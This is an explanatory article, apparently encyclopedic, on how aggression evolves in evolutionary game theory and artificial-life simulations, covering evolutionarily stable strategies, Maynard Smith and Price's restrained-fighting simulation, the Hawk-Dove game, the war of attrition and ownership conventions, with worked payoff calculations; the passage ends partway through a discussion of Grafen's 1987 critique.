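# The evolution of aggression in evolutionary game theory and artificial-life simulations

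## What does it mean for aggression to evolve?

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations in which a behaviour's success depends on how others behave, and successful behaviours become more common. It uses the tools of game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, but its players don't have to reason and can be beetles or bacteria following inherited rules. Artificial-life simulations run the same process on a computer. Researchers put programs, robot controllers or simulated creatures into a shared world, copy the successful ones with small errors, and watch what behaviour appears. Much of the research in both fields is about aggression, and in particular about when a tendency to attack or harm others leaves more copies of itself than a milder one.

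The theory took its present form from an attempt to explain why many animals fight with restraint. A male that beats its rivals gains mates or territory, so selection might be expected to produce the deadliest possible weapons and fights to the death. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) lists several examples of restraint. Males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but hold off when an opponent turns and exposes its side. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backwards that two males have to kneel to fight. The accepted explanation at the time was that restraint preserves the species. Maynard Smith and Price doubted this because it relies on selection between groups, which they thought effective only in rather special circumstances. They looked instead for an advantage to the individual that holds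 back, which required a precise account of what selection favours.

### Selection without genes

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals have different traits, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in these traits. Wherever all three hold, the make-up of the population changes. The conditions require neither genes nor struggle. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, they are under selection even though neither deprives the other of anything. Selection is therefore competitive even without fighting, and whether fighting helps individuals survive and reproduce is a separate question.

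Even molecules can meet the conditions. Lewontin described test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA molecules with an enzyme that copies them, and copying errors produced mutants. When the mixture contained a substance that inhibits copying, one resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. In twenty minutes of unchecked growth, the mutant would multiply about a thousandfold and the original about thirtyfold. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. The mutant's advantage depended on its surroundings, as does any advantage from a tendency to attack.

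Habits can also meet the conditions if people imitate whoever seems to be doing well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) treats biological and cultural change as nearly interchangeable at this level of abstraction. Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, is more cautious because cultural fitness has no settled definition. In Jansson's account, a habit's success depends on context and on how minds process it, and may have nothing to do with how many children its bearers raise. A style of fighting, for example, could spread by imitation even if it kills many of those who practise it, as long as others copy them first. Anyone who applies the theory to habits has to specify what gets copied and how to count the copies.

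Counting is easy with programs because a computer copies them outright. *Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026) describes a simulation in which up to 10,000 cells occupy a grid. Each cell has its own small neural network, a program that turns what the cell senses into an action. Cells gain and lose energy by feeding, moving and fighting, and die when their energy reaches zero or their hunger gets too high. Cells that reproduce pass on their networks.

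Selection can also act on several levels at once, and in opposite directions, so a trait that spreads within a group may badly harm the group. In one of Lewontin's examples, a variant particle in the mould *Aspergillus* displaces the normal kind inside a cell, but a mould that carries only the variant dies.

### Strategy, payoff and fitness

In evolutionary game theory, a strategy is a complete rule for how to act in a contest, including what to do first and how to respond to whatever the opponent does. If the rule involves chance, as in "attack one time in five", game theorists call it a mixed strategy. The payoff is the amount one contest adds to or subtracts from a contestant's fitness or score. Maynard Smith and Price based it on the gain from winning, the damage from serious injury, and the time and energy spent. Fitness is the expected number of copies a strategy leaves in the next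 generation, relative to the other strategies present.

Fitness often depends on how common each strategy is, which biologists call frequency dependence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the oldest worked example is Ronald Fisher's 1930 explanation of the sex ratio. When females outnumber males, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who produce sons have more grandchildren. Sons then become more common, and the advantage shrinks until it disappears at equal numbers. Aggression is also frequency-dependent. A readiness to attack increases fitness among animals that run away but may reduce it among animals that attack back.

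A rare strategy invades a population if it earns more there than the common strategy does. Maynard Smith and Price built their central concept on this test. An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is one that, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can invade. Write E(A, B) for the average payoff to a contestant that uses A against an opponent that uses B. Strategy I is an ESS if, for every alternative J,

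1. E(I, I) is at least as large as E(J, I), and
2. if the two are equal, E(I, J) is larger than E(J, J).

While J is rare, almost every opponent uses I, so the first condition usually determines whether I can resist J. The second matters only when the first is a tie. Suppose each side gets a payoff of 1 from every meeting, except that two users of J who meet get 2 each. I then ties on the first condition and fails the second. A single J in a population of I gets the same payoff as the rest, so selection does not remove it. Its numbers vary by chance until two Js meet, and from then on J does better than I and takes over.

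According to the encyclopedia, a strategy is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) exactly when it has an invasion barrier, a threshold share of the population below which any single mutant strategy loses ground. A large enough influx of newcomers may still overturn an ESS. Some games, such as the standard example of Rock-Scissors-Paper, have no ESS, and an ESS need not be good for the population that uses it.

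### One step of selection, with numbers

An ESS is a resting point. To follow a population on its way there, theorists use the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, introduced as a model of how the mix of strategies changes. A strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average:

rate of change of share = share × (payoff − average payoff)

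A simpler version applies when generations do not overlap. A strategy's new share of the population equals its old share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness. Both versions assume a large population, and the examples here also assume that opponents meet at random.

In a simple example, animals follow one of two strategies. Raiders steal food from any animal they meet, while Peacefuls leave other animals' food alone. The payoffs, invented for this example, form a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if neither defects than if both do.

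| Payoff to | against a Raider | against a Peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| Raider | 1 | 5 |
| Peaceful | 0 | 3 |

Let Raiders make up 10% of the population, and let fitness equal payoff. A Raider meets another Raider one time in ten, so it earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6 on average. A Peaceful earns 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The population average is 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.89. In the next generation the Raiders' share is 0.10 × 4.6 / 2.89, or about 15.9%.

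The average payoff falls to about 2.82 in that next generation. It keeps falling as Raiders spread, until everyone is a Raider and earns 1, whereas everyone once earned 3. Raiding is an ESS here because a lone Peaceful among Raiders earns 0. A strategy spreads when it earns more than the current average, even if that average is falling.

Raiders spread more slowly when the contest makes up a smaller part of an animal's total fitness. If every animal also gets 10 units of fitness from other sources, the Raiders' share still rises, but only to 11.3% in the first generation.

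Taylor and Jonker also worked out how the equation relates to the ESS. In the continuous version, a population near an ESS returns to it in all but degenerate cases. With separate generations it may not, because each step can overshoot. With only two strategies, they noted, an ESS and a stable resting point of the continuous equation are equivalent, but with three or more, a mixture can be stable without being an ESS.

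In the equation, a strategy whose share of the population is zero stays at zero. The equation can show whether raiding would spread only after someone has thought of raiding and included it in the payoff table. This limit explains much of the interest in simulation.

### Evolution inside a computer

A genetic algorithm creates new candidate solutions as well as selecting among existing ones. It starts with a population of solutions, usually random, and scores each one. It then keeps the best, replaces the rest with altered copies of them, and repeats the process. The alterations are mutations, which are small random changes, and often also crossover, which combines parts of two parents. The textbook chapter *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* gives an example with a population of 100, in which the best 20 survive each round.

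Neuroevolution applies this to neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) tests a version that picks parents at random from a stored set, adds random noise to their weights to produce offspring, and keeps the fittest networks from both groups combined. Other versions also change the wiring. NEAT, a widely used method from 2002, starts with very simple networks and adds neurons and connections through mutation. It also groups similar networks into species, so that an unusual design has time to improve before it must compete with the current best.

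What evolved aggression in a simulation shows depends on how success is scored. If the experimenter awards points for damaging opponents, the algorithm will select for damage, and the result is little evidence of whether damage would have been an advantage without those points. In an ecology such as Ge and Cheng's, cells persist or die out through what happens on the grid, and a recorded score can mislead. Cells that also learned during their lifetimes reached higher training scores than cells that only evolved. Yet when Ge and Cheng froze the networks and let the populations compete, the winner varied with the design of the network and from one training run to another. They had only three runs per condition, so the ranking is weak evidence. The mismatch between training scores and competition results is the more useful finding.

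Most neural networks today come from gradient training, which adjusts one network's parameters step by step in the direction that raises its reward or lowers its loss (a measure of its error). It needs no population, and nothing dies or gets copied. It also uses more detailed information. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* points out that methods for learning from reward use a signal at every time step, while an evolutionary algorithm needs only the total at the end. The extra detail helps a great deal when the goal is clear. On recognising handwritten digits, gradient training reached 98.9% accuracy and a simple genetic algorithm 82.4%, though the best evolutionary method reached 98.1%. On a simulated two-legged walker crossing random terrain, evolution averaged above 300 points and a standard gradient method 240 to 250, but only when each candidate in the evolving population was scored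 by its average over 16 attempts. With single attempts, weak walkers survived because they happened to get easy terrain, and the best evolved walker scored 220 to 230.

Evolution and gradient-based learning are not sharply separate. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that mutating a network's weights and selecting among the results is equivalent, when the mutations are very small, to gradient descent on the loss with random noise added. Their theorem takes the loss function as given, whereas in a contest a network's score shifts as its opponents change. Researchers also combine the two methods. In each of the 400 generations in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025), 150 simulated agents go through 1,000 episodes of gradient-based learning, and the best 15 then become parents.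 Offspring inherit altered versions of the weights their parents had before learning, so a parent's learning affects how many offspring it has but is not passed on to them directly.

### Four things called aggression

The word "aggression" covers different kinds of behaviour, and selection acts on them differently. In a fight over a resource, two contestants want the same food, mate or territory, and injuring the other is a means of getting it. Each would do best if the other left. Maynard Smith and Price modelled contests of this kind.

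A predator, by contrast, loses its meal if the prey leaves. In the classic predator-prey equations, which Jansson sets out, better conditions for the prey end up benefiting the predators, which then have more to eat. Rivals for a territory don't benefit from each other's prosperity in this way. The distinction can blur in simulations where combat transfers energy from one creature to another, because an attack may then be both a fight and a meal.

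Harming another animal can benefit the actor even when it brings no food or other immediate reward. A male lion that kills the cubs of the male he has displaced brings their mother back into breeding condition sooner, and so gains offspring of his own. The benefit may come much later, as when injuring a thief keeps it away the next season.

Evolutionary spite is behaviour that lowers the lifetime fitness of both the actor and the one harmed. An example would be an animal that wrecks a neighbour's nest at some risk to itself and never benefits from doing so. Because the definition uses lifetime fitness, a fight that cripples two stags is not necessarily spite. If readiness to fight raises a stag's lifetime fitness on average, the behaviour is ordinary competition. Spite in this strict sense is hard to explain because selection should ordinarily remove it, and it evolves only under special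 conditions.

In everyday speech, spite means a motive instead. A spiteful preference values another's loss for its own sake, whatever its effect on one's fitness. A creature can have either kind of spite without the other. A bacterium has no preferences, yet it could release a poison that reduces its own fitness overall. A creature could also have a spiteful preference that increases its fitness. Maynard Smith and Price suggested that an animal might benefit from being visibly and uncontrollably furious, if rivals could recognise the state and no one could fake it. Their possible example was musth, a periodic condition of bull elephants in which a dark fluid runs down the face and other elephants keep away. The bull may rise in rank and stay there after the condition has passed. If such a bull really wanted to hurt others for its own sake, the preference would be spiteful, even though it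 might well increase his fitness.

The two also require different evidence. Someone who gives up money in a laboratory experiment to reduce a stranger's earnings may have a spiteful preference, but the experiment does not measure anyone's lifetime fitness. In a simulation of simple inherited rules, the researcher can count every descendant, but the agents may have no preferences.

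## How much fighting is evolutionarily stable?

Restraint that benefited only the species would be hard to maintain. If every other male held back, an unrestrained fighter would win repeatedly and leave more sons like himself, long before the species suffered any harm. Maynard Smith and Price therefore used a computer simulation to test whether selection on individuals could produce restraint even in theory. Their examples make the extent of restraint in nature seem more certain than it is. In *Evolution and Theory of Games*, a review for the London Review of Books, Mark Ridley accepted that restrained fighting exists but noted that biologists dispute how common it is. He thought the ethologist Konrad Lorenz had probably exaggerated it.

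### Five ways to fight

In the simulation, two equally strong animals take turns. On each turn an animal can make a conventional move, such as a display or a wrestling hold, make a dangerous move, such as a bite, or retreat and lose. Each dangerous move has a 0.10 chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which then has to retreat. The animals have no memory of earlier contests. Maynard Smith and Price programmed five strategies:

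- Mouse never attacks, and retreats from the first dangerous move before any injury is possible.
- Hawk makes only dangerous moves, and continues until it suffers a serious injury or its opponent retreats.
- Bully attacks an opponent that merely displays. If the opponent hits back, Bully switches to display, and it retreats at the second blow.
- Retaliator displays, but answers every dangerous move with one of its own.
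- Prober-Retaliator behaves like Retaliator, except that 5% of the time it tries a dangerous move unprovoked. It keeps attacking if the opponent does not hit back, and otherwise returns to display.

Winning was worth +60 and a serious injury −100. Each dangerous move that caused only a scratch cost its victim 2 points. Any animal that avoided serious injury also received a bonus for saved time, from 0 in the longest contests to 20 in the shortest. Retreating unhurt carried no penalty. The five strategies make fifteen possible pairings, and the computer ran 2,000 contests of each. These are the average payoffs to the strategy named at the left:

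| Payoff to | against Hawk | against Retaliator | against Mouse | against Prober-Retaliator | against Bully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −19.5 | −18.1 | 80.0 | −18.9 | 74.6 |
| Retaliator | −22.3 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 23.1 | 57.1 |
| Mouse | 19.5 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 17.2 | 19.5 |
| Prober-Retaliator | −20.1 | 26.9 | 56.7 | 21.9 | 59.4 |
| Bully | 4.9 | 11.9 | 80.0 | 11.2 | 41.5 |

When nearly everyone is a Hawk, only the "against Hawk" column matters. Hawks earn −19.5 there, close to the midpoint between a win and a serious injury, because each of two equal Hawks wins half the time. A Mouse never wins against a Hawk, but it earns 19.5 by leaving at once. Bully earns 4.9, which is also better than Hawk's payoff, so Hawk is not an ESS.

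Among Retaliators, a Hawk has to fight every opponent and earns −18.1, while the Retaliators display to one another and earn 29.0. Bullies and Prober-Retaliators also earn less than 29.0 there, and only Mouse earns as much. Retaliation doesn't help an animal that meets a Hawk, since a Retaliator earns −22.3 in that contest, the lowest payoff in the table. The strategy succeeds because Hawks can't become common among Retaliators, so a Retaliator seldom has to fight back.

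Maynard Smith and Price expected a population of mostly Retaliators and Prober-Retaliators. Unprovoked attacks are beneficial only against Mouse, and with these payoffs Prober-Retaliator overtakes Retaliator once Mice exceed 7% of the population. They pointed out that real populations always include some animals that behave like Mouse because they are young, old or ill.

They also described two changes that they said would make Hawk stable. One was to raise the chance of injury from 0.10 to 0.90, so that whoever strikes first usually wins and retaliation comes too late. They thought such species would be rare, because selection also acts through an animal's relatives and would oppose weapons that dangerous. This change makes Hawk stable if the first blow can also catch an animal that is trying to run, but not under the published rules. Under those rules, Mouse escapes before the first blow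 can hurt it, so it would still earn nearly 20 among Hawks. Two Hawks would average −10 at best, since one gains 60 plus a bonus of up to 20 and the other loses 100.

The other change was to give retreating unhurt the same payoff as serious injury, −100. This describes a species in which a male fights only once in his life, so retreating loses him his only chance to breed. A Mouse among Hawks would then score about −80, compared with about −20 for a Hawk. For the opposite case, a long-lived species with many chances to mate, they suggested a payoff of −500 for injury, with selection favouring even more caution.

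### Was Retaliator really stable?

Retaliator does not meet Maynard Smith and Price's definition of an ESS, although they called it one despite its tie with Mouse. Neither strategy ever attacks first, so both earn 29.0 in every combination of the two. Retaliator therefore fails the definition's second condition, which covers ties, and selection favors neither strategy until a third appears.

Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, used the replicator equation to model how the mix of strategies changes over time. Their simplified payoff table assumed only the order of the gains and losses, not their exact sizes. Mice can build up by chance in a population of Retaliators, because selection doesn't act against them. Once there are enough Mice, Hawks, Bullies or Prober-Retaliators can spread by exploiting them, and the population may go through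 a whole cycle before it returns to Retaliators.

Gale and Eaves made a more serious correction in 1975. They found a second stable outcome in the same game, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies, as Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) report in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. The 1973 payoffs confirm it. In a population of 58% Hawks and 42% Bullies, both strategies earn 20.4. A rare Mouse earns 19.5, a Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and a Retaliator 11.4, so none can invade. If either Hawks or Bullies become more common than in this mixture, they earn less than the other strategy.

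The simulation therefore supports restraint less strongly than Maynard Smith and Price claimed. A population made up mostly of Retaliators keeps out Hawks, but one that starts near the Hawk-Bully mixture remains violent, even though its members would earn 29.0 if they were all Retaliators. Maynard Smith and Parker concluded that the pattern a species evolves depends on how its ancestors behaved.

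Zeeman, in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, connected the two corrections. He described Retaliator as only a weak attractor (an attractor is a state that nearby populations move towards). Tiny changes in the original game's payoffs alter its long-run behaviour. When Zeeman adjusted the game to remove this sensitivity, Retaliator became a proper attractor, but a competing attractor, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies, also appeared. He thought this mixture might be relevant to the evolution of pecking orders.

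Retaliator also stops being evolutionarily stable when two Retaliators together lose more from a long display than the prize is worth. A Bully that leaves as soon as it meets resistance then does better. Schuster and colleagues found that the population settles into a mixture of Bullies and Retaliators. With a prize of 4, a combined loss of 6 from the time spent when two Retaliators meet, and a loss of 10 from injury, a third of the population are Bullies.

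### The Hawk-Dove game

Much of this complexity comes from letting animals react during a contest. Maynard Smith and Parker also analysed a simpler game with two strategies. Hawk always escalates to a fight, and Dove displays but retreats if attacked. V is the value of the resource, and C is the cost of serious injury.

| Payoff to | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
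| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

Two Hawks fight until one of them is hurt. Each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C, so the average payoff is (V − C)/2. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk takes the whole resource and the Dove leaves unhurt. Two Doves only display, which doesn't reduce their payoffs, and each wins half the time.

If p is the share of Hawks and opponents meet at random, the average payoffs are

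Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

Dove: (1 − p)V/2

Subtracting the average Dove payoff from the average Hawk payoff gives (V − pC)/2, where p is the share of Hawks. When V is greater than C, this is positive for every p, so Hawks take over. When V is less than C, Hawks do better than Doves while their share is below V/C and worse while it is above, so the population settles at a Hawk share of V/C.

The same balance results if every animal plays Hawk with probability V/C. To check that this mixed strategy is an ESS, suppose a few mutants play Hawk with some other probability q. Every strategy earns the same against the common strategy, so the second ESS condition applies. Against the mutants, the common strategy earns C(V/C − q)²/2 more than they earn against each other. This difference is positive because q differs from V/C, so the mutants lose whether they are more or less aggressive than the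 rest. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games*, a 2026 paper, gives the same payoff difference and points out that the mixture is no longer a best response once the population moves away from V/C. This is compatible with evolutionary stability, because a slight excess of Hawks gives Doves an advantage, which brings the population back.

When V = 40 and C = 100, Hawks that start at 10% of the population average 33 and Doves 18, so Hawks spread until they reach 40%. At that point, a Hawk averages 0.4 × (−30) + 0.6 × 40 = 12, and a Dove averages 0.6 × 20 = 12, so neither has an advantage. Two Hawks meet and fight in 16% of contests, a Hawk meets a Dove in 48%, and two Doves meet in 36%. Selection therefore stops well short of constant fighting, but the average payoff is still well below the 20 that everyone would earn if all were Doves, which would be best for the population.

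Fights occur in a share (V/C)² of contests, and the loser of each suffers damage C, so the average damage per contest is V²/C. This average falls as C rises, because more dangerous weapons make each injury worse but reduce the number of fights by a larger factor. The table shows this for a resource worth 40, with the population at its stable mix.

| Cost of injury (C) | Hawks | Contests that are fights | Damage per contest | Average payoff |
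|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 20 | 10 |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 40 | 0 |
| 50 | 80% | 64% | 32 | 4 |
| 100 | 40% | 16% | 16 | 12 |
| 200 | 20% | 4% | 8 | 16 |

Damage is greatest when the fitness lost to an injury (C) equals the fitness gained from the resource. Below that point everyone fights, so more severe injuries increase the damage. Above it, Hawks become rarer as injuries become more severe, which outweighs the extra harm per injury. This reduction takes time because behaviour has to evolve. If C suddenly rose from 100 to 200, damage would first double from 16 to 32, then fall to 8 as Hawks became rarer.

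The decline in damage in Hawk-Dove also depends on there being only two levels of violence. Maynard Smith and Parker analysed a graduated contest in which each animal chooses how much risk of injury it will accept. The contest escalates to the lower of the two limits, and if neither animal has been hurt by then, the one with the higher limit wins. When C exceeds V, the ESS is a mixture of many different limits, and the average risk an animal accepts is V/(V + C), or about 29% in the example with V = 40 and C = 100. Injuries occur in a fraction V/C of contests, so raising C makes them rarer, as it does in Hawk-Dove, but the average damage per contest stays at V, the full value of the resource. In the example, injuries occur in 40% of contests, compared with 16% in Hawk-Dove.

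### Small populations

The calculations so far assume a population so large that one animal's success has no effect on the average. In a small population, a Hawk can gain an advantage by making its competitors worse off. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, call a strategy insuperable if its user never earns less than the opponent. Hawk is insuperable however large C is, because it ties with another Hawk and earns V against a Dove, which earns nothing. In a population of one Hawk and one Dove, the Hawk gets the whole resource and has no other Hawk to injure it. As the population grows, Hawks meet each other more often and risk injuries that Doves avoid.

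Chalub and Souza calculated the chance that one Hawk's descendants would eventually take over a population of Doves, and compared it with the chance under pure luck, which is one divided by the population size. With a prize (V) of 3 and an injury cost (C) of 10, a lone Hawk did better than luck only in populations of up to about 13. In large populations where payoffs only slightly affect reproduction, a lone Hawk does better than luck if V/C is above 1/3. V/C was 0.4 in the earlier example, so a lone Hawk there would have better-than-luck odds at any population size.

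Whether real animals show this effect is unclear. Chalub and Souza say there is little evidence on how aggression varies with population size. They also say that members of small populations are often close relatives, which tends to make them less aggressive.

### Do individuals mix, or does the population split?

A Hawk share of 40% can mean that every animal escalates 40% of the time, or that 40% of animals always escalate and the rest never do. The basic replicator equation is the same for both populations because it includes only the overall frequency of each action.

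Biologists had argued that, in finite populations, chance would favour animals that mix Hawk and Dove actions. Random births and deaths keep pushing the share of Hawk actions above or below V/C. Pure Hawks do worst when the share is above V/C and pure Doves do worst when it is below, while animals that mix avoid the worst result. By this argument, a large enough population should almost certainly end up with everyone mixing, but this did not happen in some simulations.

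Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers explained the disagreement mathematically in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (2026). They modelled a population of pure Hawks, pure Doves and mixers, with V/C equal to one half. Mixers have an advantage, but as the population size increases, their chance of taking over levels off below 100%. If the three types start in equal numbers, the formula gives mixers about a 51% chance, compared with 33% by luck alone. Simulations with 2,000 animals matched the formula.

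When mixers lose, Hawks and Doves coexist, and the expected time until one of them disappears grows exponentially with population size. A new mixer can still invade, but a few Hawks and Doves have almost no chance of displacing an established population of mixers. If these are the only three types, Nunn and colleagues would expect mixers to dominate over the longest periods.

Other probabilities of fighting make long-lasting splits between aggressive and peaceful types more likely. Suppose some animals always escalate and the rest escalate less often than the stable share. Selection favours mutants among the less aggressive animals that fight slightly more often, but so weakly that chance can overcome it, and a larger population doesn't change this. Even with the same payoffs, one species might therefore consist of individuals that vary their behaviour, and another of distinct aggressive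 and peaceful types.

### Fighting between neighbours

Random meetings are also unrealistic for animals that mostly meet their neighbours. Yao, Xu and Cooney (2025), in *Pattern Formation in Agent-Based and PDE Models for Evolutionary Games*, simulated Hawks and Doves in a row of 100 patches with V = 4 and C = 6. Animals competed only within their patch. Higher payoffs led to more births, and crowding to more deaths. If location made no difference, each patch would hold about 444 Hawks and 222 Doves.

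When animals moved at random and Hawks moved more than about fifty times as fast as Doves, some patches came to hold many more animals than others. Both Hawks and Doves then earned more on average and became more numerous. Doves could build up in some places while the Hawks spread out. In equations for the same process, random movement produces such patterns only if C is less than 2V, that is, when Hawks would be the majority in a well-mixed population. The effect would therefore not occur with V = 40 and C = 100.

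Purposeful movement had the opposite effect. In a model by Yao and colleagues, Doves moved to neighbouring patches where Doves earned more, while Hawks largely ignored payoffs. Once the Doves' preference was strong enough, average payoffs and numbers fell for both types. Hawks ended up earning less than Doves, but even Doves did worse than they would have in a well-mixed population.

Living among fixed neighbours can also favour Hawks. The evidence comes mainly from the snowdrift game, which has the same payoff ranking as Hawk-Dove, with cooperators in place of Doves. Hauert and Doebeli found in 2004 that spatial structure inhibits cooperation in this game, and *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) treats the result as established. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, cooperators can protect one another by forming clusters. The games probably differ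 because each animal in Hawk-Dove does best by doing the opposite of its neighbour, so a Hawk can exploit a cluster of Doves.

Communication can reverse the effect. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) describes simulations on a 40-by-40 grid in which cooperation in the snowdrift game rose substantially when players could send signals and adjust their behaviour to those they received. Neighbours came to attach similar meanings to the same signals and used these local conventions to decide whom to treat as a cooperative partner.

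## What settles a contest without a fight?

The Hawk-Dove game assumes that two Doves can display without losing fitness, but then neither would have a reason to leave first. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) distinguishes two kinds of harmless contest. In a tournament, such as a pushing match between stags with locked antlers, the stronger animal wins. In a display, the animal that continues longer wins, without any test of strength. The model for displays is called the war of attrition.

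### The war of attrition

Two equally matched animals want a resource worth V. Each has a limit on how long it will continue, measured by the fitness it would lose in that time. The animal with the lower limit leaves first. Both have by then lost the amount of fitness set by that lower limit, and the winner also gains V. If V is 10 and the limits are 3 and 8, the loser gets −3 and the winner gets 10 − 3 = 7.

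No fixed limit is an ESS. If every animal has the same limit m, each wins half the time and averages V/2 − m. A mutant that holds out slightly longer wins every contest and gets V − m, so higher limits spread. They can't rise indefinitely, because the average payoff is negative once m exceeds V/2. A mutant that leaves at once and gets 0 then also does better than the rest.

A random limit can be stable if every possible limit earns the same against it. Consider an animal that could stay for a short extra time costing dx. If its opponent has a chance h·dx of leaving in that time, staying brings an average gain of V·h·dx at a cost of dx. The two are equal only if h = 1/V. Each animal must therefore be equally likely to leave at every moment, however long the contest has already lasted. A constant rate of leaving gives an exponential distribution of limits, with probability density

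p(x) = (1/V) exp(−x/V)

The chance that an animal would pay more than x is exp(−x/V), and the average limit is V.

All limits do equally well against this strategy, so the first ESS condition is a tie and stability depends on the second. Against a mutant with a fixed limit m, the random strategy earns 2V exp(−m/V) − V, while two such mutants each earn V/2 − m when they meet. The random strategy's advantage is always at least 0.19V, its value when m is about 0.69V, so selection removes the mutant.

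With V = 10, 39% of animals would quit before their costs reached 5, and 13.5% would continue until their costs exceeded 20, twice the value of the resource. Continuing that long isn't a mistake in the model, because leaving doesn't recover the costs already incurred and the prospects from any point on are the same as at the start. A contest ends as soon as either animal leaves, so the average cost to each is half the average limit, or 5, and their combined cost averages 10, the full value of the resource. Each animal also wins half the time, which is worth 5 on average, so its expected gain is zero.

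A contest in a population like this uses up only V, which Maynard Smith explained is the difference between winning and losing. V may be much less than the whole value of the resource, so the population need not burn all the energy in its food and starve. For a food item, V is the energy the loser must spend to find another, and for a territory it is the difference between breeding there and breeding in the next-best place. The contests are still wasteful, and the population would do best if every display were very short.

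The model also implies that animals should hide how long they intend to continue. If announcements alone settled contests, every animal would announce that it would never leave. If announcements were always true, an opponent could outlast anyone who announced a limit below V and play the random strategy against the rest. Selection should therefore favour displays of constant intensity. Maynard Smith found some support in a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish. Their contests varied greatly in length, and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until close to the end.

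Male dung flies provide a numerical test of the war of attrition. They wait at cow pats for females, which arrive less often as the pat gets stale. A male that stays longer than his rivals has the late arrivals to himself, but misses the females at fresher pats. Maynard Smith and Parker report that the males' waiting times have the exponential distribution the model predicts, and that males that leave early mate about as often as males that leave late. Because many males compete at once, this evidence supports the model's general logic more than its two-animal version.

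### Ownership as a coin toss

Two rational opponents in a war of attrition could save all the time and energy they would spend on it by tossing a coin. Animals can get the same result if they recognise some difference between their roles, such as who arrived first. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that such a difference can settle a contest even if it has no effect on who would win a fight or on what the resource is worth to either animal.

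Take a Hawk-Dove contest in which each animal is equally often the owner and the intruder. The strategy known as Bourgeois plays Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder. To see whether it is stable, consider each role separately in a population where everyone else follows it:

- An intruder faces an owner that will fight. Yielding earns 0, and fighting earns (V − C)/2, which is negative when V is below C.
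- An owner faces an intruder that will yield. Playing Hawk earns V, and playing Dove earns only V/2.

Any departure from the rule reduces an animal's payoff, so Bourgeois is an ESS when V is less than C. If everyone followed the opposite rule, "yield if owner, fight if intruder", the payoffs would be the same with the roles exchanged. That rule is therefore stable too, and whichever rule becomes established first will persist.

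With V = 40 and C = 100, animals that follow either convention never fight, so they average 20, compared with 12 at the Hawk-Dove equilibrium. The mixture of 40% Hawk and 60% Dove is no longer stable once animals can recognise their roles. Bourgeois earns 12 against it, the same as everyone else, but Bourgeois animals average 20 against each other, while the mixture earns only 8 against Bourgeois.

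The war of attrition works the same way. Suppose owners are willing to persist until their losses exceed V, and intruders leave at once. Neither side then loses time or energy in the contest, and an intruder that tried to outlast an owner would lose more than the prize was worth.

A convention can be stable even when it favours the animal more likely to lose a fight. Suppose the larger of two animals wins 60% of fights, but the population's rule is that the larger one yields. With V = 40 and C = 100, a larger animal that broke the rule would average 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 100 = −16, so it does better to yield. If larger animals won 80% of fights, breaking the rule would earn 12 and the convention would collapse. Maynard Smith and Parker thought such paradoxical rules unlikely in nature. The opposite rule is stable whenever the paradoxical one is, and it usually evolves from a wider range of starting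 points. For example, suppose owners have more to gain in a war of attrition where the population ignores ownership. A mutant that persists only as owner can invade because it competes only for the larger prize, while a mutant that persists only as intruder can't.

Any such convention works only if both animals agree on their roles. Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment in which Gilbert made two male swallowtail butterflies disagree about their roles. Males of this species hold hilltops where females come to mate, and a newcomer normally leaves soon after the resident challenges him. Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks, keeping each in darkness on the other days. When he released both on the same day, they had a long and physically damaging contest. Neither male was obviously stronger or had more to gain, so prior occupation seems to be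 what usually prevents such fights.

Hans Kummer got a similar result with hamadryas baboons, whose males keep long-term possession of females. He left a male with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched, then let the second male in. The second male avoided conflict. When Kummer later reversed the two males' roles with another female, the male that had won before gave way. A fixed difference in strength can't explain both outcomes, but whichever male was there first may have valued the female more because of the effort he had put into forming the bond.

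Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, recalled that biologists had tried hard to show that owners win because they have more at stake. He argued that this was sometimes true but usually irrelevant, since ownership would settle the contest even if the resource were worth the same to both animals.

### Losers with nothing to lose

Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, found a more serious problem with the Bourgeois calculation, which treats the value of the resource (V) and the cost of losing a fight (C) as fixed, although both depend on what the population does. An intruder that loses a fight may lose its chance of breeding later, but a convention that protects owners reduces that chance, so the intruder has less to lose by fighting.

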